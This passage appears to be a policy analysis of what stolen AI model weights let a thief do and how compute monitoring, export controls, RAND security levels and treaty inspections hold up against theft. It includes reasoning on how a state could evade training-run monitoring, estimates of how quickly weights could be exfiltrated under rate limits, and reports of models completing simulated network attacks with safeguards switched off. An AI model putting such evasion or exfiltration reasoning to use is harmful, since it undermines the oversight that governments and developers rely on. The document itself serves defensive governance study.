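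The growth rate seems fairly reliable for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction from the 3.6-month figure would put a year's growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So the same tenfold gap can represent a small or a large difference in ability.

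Models may also be improving more slowly at work that is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with companies' data on their own research work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI reports and 41 times the one Google reports, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In 2025, however, Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks. If Naam is right about the more recent data, a stolen model goes out of date more slowly at ordinary work than the factor of ten suggests.

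### What theft adds over free models

The alternative to stealing a model is often to download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights. The best of these are Chinese, and several groups have estimated how far they trail the best closed models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months across many abilities in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months on cyber tasks in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the highest estimate, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in its April evaluation.

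With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a lag of four to eight months means that a stolen model's time horizon is roughly 2.2 to 4.7 times as long as that of the best free model. If the lag stays the same, free models will catch up with the stolen one in four to eight months.

The advantage could last longer than these estimates, because they compare released models and a thief might take an unreleased one. It could also last longer if open-weight developers fall further behind or stop publishing. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

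### Abilities that remain dangerous

Some harms depend on whether a model can do a particular task, regardless of how much better the newest models are. For example, a working pathogen design still works after a developer releases a stronger model.

AISI's tests show how suddenly a model can become good enough to complete a cyberattack. The institute has models attack simulated computer networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

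By December, two models had beaten a much harder cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results better reflect what a thief with the weights could do than what an ordinary customer could. The test was easier than a real attack in that nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

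How long a stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra stayed dangerous would depend partly on how quickly its targets updated their software. The copy could presumably still break into the same network in 2030, but real networks change, and defenders can use newer models to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI found that even GLM-5.3, a free open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

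A stolen model's ageing therefore does little to limit harms that need only a fixed level of ability. Free models do more to limit what theft adds, because once one of them can be used for the same harm, the stolen model adds little. But AISI regards the time free models take to catch up as time for defenders to prepare, and a thief can use the new ability before defenders are ready.

### Stealing again

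A thief that keeps access to a developer's network could copy each new model without training one. It would fall behind by at most a factor of 3.2 if it stole a new model every six months, or 1.8 if it stole one every three months. To stay ahead of free models, it would need a new copy at least every four to eight months, if their current lag holds.

Each theft is another chance to get caught. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of noticing each one. The chance that six thefts all go unnoticed is then 0.9^6, or 53%. The real chance of going unnoticed could be much higher for an insider with legitimate access, or much lower if investigating one theft exposes the rest. Discovery would also reveal the earlier thefts.

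Newer models may also need more chips to run, as in the larger version of the worked example. That would make the thief easier to catch, but inspectors would still have to detect inference, since there would be no training run to find.

The argument that a stolen model soon becomes obsolete is much weaker if a state can steal newer models repeatedly. The argument then depends on developers preventing further thefts, and compute monitoring does not prevent them.

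### Training the stolen model further

A thief can also improve a stolen model for much less than it costs to train a new one. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

Much of this work is inference. At the utilisation rates in the worked example, generating text takes 57% of the chip time if the thief trains on every token it generates, and 84% if it trains on only a quarter of them.

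In 90 days, the example's 2,000 H100s could generate about 2.2 trillion tokens and train on all of them. Generation and training together would take 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15% of the compute used in the original run. That is below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models but 35 times MIRI's proposed limit on further training. The fleet would exceed MIRI's limit in less than three days. The limit could restrain the thief only if inspectors could find the fleet or see what a declared fleet was doing.

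A thief would probably improve a stolen model unevenly. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Hacking also suits this method, because software can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. The thief would have more trouble improving the model's judgement about strategy or research.

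The original developer will be doing the same training with far more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. If so, the gains that take little compute will run out and further progress will depend on more chips, which favours the developer. Further training can keep a stolen model useful for longer, especially at a narrow task, but a small fleet of chips would not keep it at the frontier for long.

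### Speeding up the thief's own research

A stolen model might be most valuable for doing AI research. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

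Suppose a rival starts eight months behind the leader, and AI then doubles the pace of the leader's research but not the rival's. In a year, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows from 8 months' worth to 20. If a stolen model also doubled the rival's pace, the gap would stay at 8. The theft could therefore stop the rival from falling further behind, but it would not close the gap unless the rival gained more from AI than the leader did. The theft would help less if the rival already used good models of its own.

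A thief with few chips would probably gain less from the model than Anthropic has. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold acceleration rules out the view that a compute shortage would already have held research back strongly, but thinks a shortage could do so later. Some methods may also show their value only in large training runs. A thief with 10,000 chips would meet both problems sooner than a company with several hundred thousand.

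To benefit fully from the research, the thief eventually has to train a new model. The obsolescence argument is strongest here, because that training run produces the signal inspectors look for. But if the stolen model had found a more efficient training method, the run would be smaller and monitoring would regain less of the value it lost through the theft.

### Fast growth, slow growth and a halt

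The 3.6-month doubling time may not last. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The table compares today's pace, a return to seven months, and an agreed halt to frontier training. It assumes free models stay four to eight months behind as long as development continues.

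| Pace | Frontier's lead over a year-old stolen model | Stolen model's lead over free models when taken | Schemes that regain force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 10 times | 2.2 to 4.7 times | Training caps, chip controls and sabotage threats, against a thief trying to keep up |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2.2 times | The same schemes, but later |
| Agreed halt | None | The gap at the time of the halt | Chip counts and checks on which models operators run |

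Fast growth at the frontier helps schemes that aim to stop a state from staying there. A thief who can't steal again has to start preparing a large training run within months, and export controls make the chips for it harder to get. The run also gives training caps and threats of sabotage a visible target again. These schemes still don't stop a thief who uses the model for one cyber campaign or a weapons project and doesn't care that it will soon be out of date.

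If growth is slow, a thief can put off training for longer and stay close to the leader. Monitoring training would do little in the meantime, so governments would have to rely more on intelligence, model registers and customer checks that cover inference. But they would have more time to expose the operation. If the chance of exposure were 20% each year, it would reach 59% over four years. The stolen model would also have a smaller initial advantage over free models, provided they did not fall more months behind the leader.

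A successful halt removes the pressure to replace the stolen model, and weights stockpiled beforehand could remain among the best in the world. Free models would also stop catching up if their developers obeyed the same limits. Monitoring training would still stop the thief from building a successor. Limits on undeclared chips would restrict how many copies the thief could run, and a register of models with verified origins could restrict the stolen model's use in declared data centres.

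## What the proposals assume about weight security

A thief who can keep stealing newer models never needs a training run, so the value of monitoring training depends partly on how well developers guard their weights. Most of the main proposals discuss theft, but they draw different conclusions from it.

| Work | Relevant passage | Position on secure weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | An illegally trained model's weights "may from then on be copied undetectably", and preventing this is "beyond the scope of this work" | States the gap and sets it aside |
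| Sastry and colleagues | Thieves can steal models, so governments should govern development | Leaves the condition unstated |
| Scher and Thiergart | Checking a model's use requires that "all copies of the model that are running are known" | States the condition |
| Harack and colleagues | Both main designs depend on "cutting-edge security" | States the condition, mainly for the verification system |
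| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Superpower-proof" security is implausible | Rejects it as a basis for policy between great powers |

Sastry and colleagues come closest to assuming weight security without saying so. They cite the risk of theft as a reason to govern development, but do not add there that developers must then keep the finished model secure. This omission matters when a regulator allows a training run on certain conditions, because those conditions bind the developer but not someone who steals the model.

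Shavit suggests a partial remedy. Since regulators could see large training runs, they could require better protection of the resulting weights against theft before approving a run. Shavit does not propose using hardware to enforce rules on how models are used, because that would mean policing people's personal computers.

Harack and colleagues require the equipment that checks compliance to withstand skilled state hackers. Even equipment that did so would not recover a copy of the weights stolen before the system was built.

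### Why monitoring inference needs confined weights

Suppose two governments agree that a powerful model may run only alongside a filter that blocks help with weapons. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors would have to know about every running copy and confirm that each one had the filter; one unknown copy is enough to break the agreement.

Their preferred solution is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them, and perhaps a few others, and to monitor those sites closely. They list weight security among the measures that governments need to start early, warning that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference". Nobody can be sure of finding a copy once it has left, and security good enough to stop the best state hackers could take many years to build.

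*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) reports one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, both by people who had been given access.

Keeping model weights confined under a treaty is harder than ordinary security. A company normally wants to keep its weights inside the building, but under a treaty the company or its government might want a secret copy somewhere else. The security therefore has to work against the people who run the site, and a rival government must be able to check that it works.

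In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that confinement was one to five years away. They considered three other ways to keep track of copies:

- Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could use them, but a state might break into those chips.
- A monitored data centre could do one small but essential part of every calculation. This is speculative, because thieves must be unable to reproduce that part themselves.
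- Governments could restrict what nearly all the world's AI chips may run. Scher and Thiergart put this two to six years away and doubted that it would give a strong guarantee.

They thought chip restrictions might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 leading chips. The model in the worked example needs only three H100s to hold its weights at one byte per parameter, and even the version with seven times as many parameters needs only about 18. Chip restrictions would therefore have to cover very small clusters, while confinement works the same way for a model of any size.

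Scher and Thiergart also point out that strong export controls and very strong weight security could make an international agreement unnecessary for a time. If other countries could neither train a frontier model nor steal one, the United States could control frontier AI through its own laws.

That looks less likely in 2026, when Chinese developers are publishing models only months behind the frontier. One of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios also shows a limit to the idea, because security can add one reason for a treaty while removing another. In it, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and nobody steals its best model. China then threatens war because it fears what the Americans will do with their lead, and the two countries negotiate an agreement anyway.

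### RAND's five security levels

In a report for RAND, Nevo and colleagues created the scale that most people now use to discuss weight security. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and identified 38 ways attackers might steal weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
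|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept on servers and never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Tighter limits on access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
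| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

An operation that SL5 is meant to withstand might involve 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. RAND (2024) says that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but it says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 impossible with the technology of the time. They thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop, and doubted that companies would develop them without a deliberate push. Companies would probably also need help from national security agencies.

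The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the system, and both sides have a point. The example model's weights take up 200 gigabytes. Eighty copies of the model writing at full speed produce about 16 kilobytes of text a second. If the limit were set at that rate, a thief would need at least 145 days to take the weights, even if nothing else left the building. But a public service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes, or twenty times the size of the weights. A limit loose enough for that service would let a thief take the weights in just over an hour.

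Rate limits can therefore protect a model that a few researchers use internally much better than one that serves the public. RAND likewise reserved full isolation for weights outside production use and found no feasible way to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

### Where the leading developers stand

Developers do not publicly rate themselves on RAND's scale, as Thiergart notes in the undated talk *Security*. Thiergart also says that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, although this was becoming less common. A developer that allowed it would fail one of SL2's basic storage rules, even if the rest of its security was good.

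Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had placed Claude Opus 4 under a standard meant to stop most non-state attackers, but it did not claim that this would stop the most sophisticated state operations. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticised Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's commitments from the same year. Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

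Nevo blames weak security on companies' incentives. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and it may fall behind rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. Nevo concludes that the United States would need years to protect its AI from other states, and that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model while defending it against them. Full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

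The best evidence from 2026 is indirect. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements. The task force is a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. It wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. A goal that far off suggests that the leading developers have not yet reached SL5, and it roughly matches RAND's five-year estimate.

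Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating its own AI research, which therefore gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company would keep the model's weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only approved code. Each enclave's outgoing link would be deliberately slow, and anything too large for it would have to leave on encrypted physical media. The enclaves would sit within a larger research network with no internet connection.

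Several parts of this design do not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to help keep their memory private, and the security guarantees for commercial AI chips generally do not cover physical attacks. Fixing this in new chips takes years. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. Training across several sites might become impractical if they can exchange large files only by courier.

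Meanwhile, attackers are becoming more capable. RAND categorized them in 2024, before AI models could break into well-defended test networks on their own, as two did in the AI Security Institute's December tests. If criminals can hire the equivalent of a skilled hacking team for a few hundred dollars, SL3 may no longer stop them.

### Inspections that could leak the weights

Harack and colleagues call the main political difficulty the "transparency-security tradeoff". A state has to reveal information to show that it is keeping an agreement, and it may believe that doing so makes it less secure. This fear is well founded for weights, because an inspector who can read a developer's code may also learn how to steal its model, and a monitoring device beside the chips could be a spying device.

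Strict secrecy makes a treaty harder to verify. The SL5 draft would isolate the network, let only the most thoroughly vetted staff move around unescorted, and have the company's own security chief certify the site. These rules are sensible for keeping out foreign agents, but they would also keep out foreign inspectors, who would have no way of knowing whether the site was running a forbidden project.

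One response, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to have inspectors live at the site for a while with limited contact with home. Governments could do this without new technology. If AI is advancing quickly, whatever the inspectors learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years. Under a halt, however, old secrets would stay valuable.

Governments could also automate the checks. In Harack and colleagues' designs, chips or network devices would record hashes of a site's data. Software in a neutral data centre would later test the data itself and report only the result, much as a trusted cluster does for a model register.

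The chip-based version could start soonest because some leading chips already have the confidential-computing features it needs, but researchers still have to find out how well these features resist the most sophisticated attacks. The network version needs new devices, which might take only months to build. Both sides could use older manufacturing methods to make these devices together and then inspect them, whereas nobody can check the entire structure of a finished AI chip without destroying it. The cost and difficulty of installing the devices everywhere are unknown.

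The neutral data centre is the hardest part. Each side would need to trust that no chip maker or other supplier had hidden a flaw in it, and Scher and Thiergart think this could take years of joint work. If it received several countries' frontier models, it would also be one of the most attractive targets in the world. It would need something like SL5 security, which is harder to achieve under shared control than under one company.

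Scher and Thiergart mention a more distant option, an AI inspector that both sides trust to examine a model and report only its conclusions. In 2024 they estimated that this was one to four years away, provided that such systems became trustworthy and much harder to trick. In the meantime, states could keep AI data centres away from military bases so that inspectors could see fewer unrelated secrets.

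### Can other controls replace security?

Whether a scheme strictly requires secure weights depends on what it is meant to guarantee. After weights are stolen, inspectors can still tell whether anyone has trained a model above a treaty's cap, although the cap then protects people less. But a guarantee that a particular model will always run with certain safeguards fails once a single copy is stolen. That guarantee requires secure weights unless governments control almost every chip that could run the model.

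Other controls can help limit how widely a stolen model is used. Chip counts and provenance checks would restrict a public service or a large research fleet, but would hardly restrict a specialist team with 16 chips. Controls on what chips may run aren't a quick substitute for confinement, since by Scher and Thiergart's estimates they would take at least as long.

A leading state with its own data centres could get past both moderate security (SL3 or SL4) and chip limits. Good protection at those levels would stop many criminals and smaller states, which are also the thieves most likely to be short of chips. Stopping a leading state would take SL5 at the developer or intrusive inspections at that state's sites, and neither is available now.

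Security also has to work at every company with a comparable model. If five developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding theft in a given year, the chance that all five avoid it for three years is 0.9^15, or 21%. Even perfect protection for weights would not protect training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes these as spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation.

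Better security does nothing about copies that thieves already have. If developers keep training stronger models, security that arrives in 2029 could still protect the ones that matter most by then. Under a halt, developers would not train stronger models to replace any that had been stolen, so governments that want a halt should secure the leading models before it begins and assume that rivals may already have any model that was poorly guarded.
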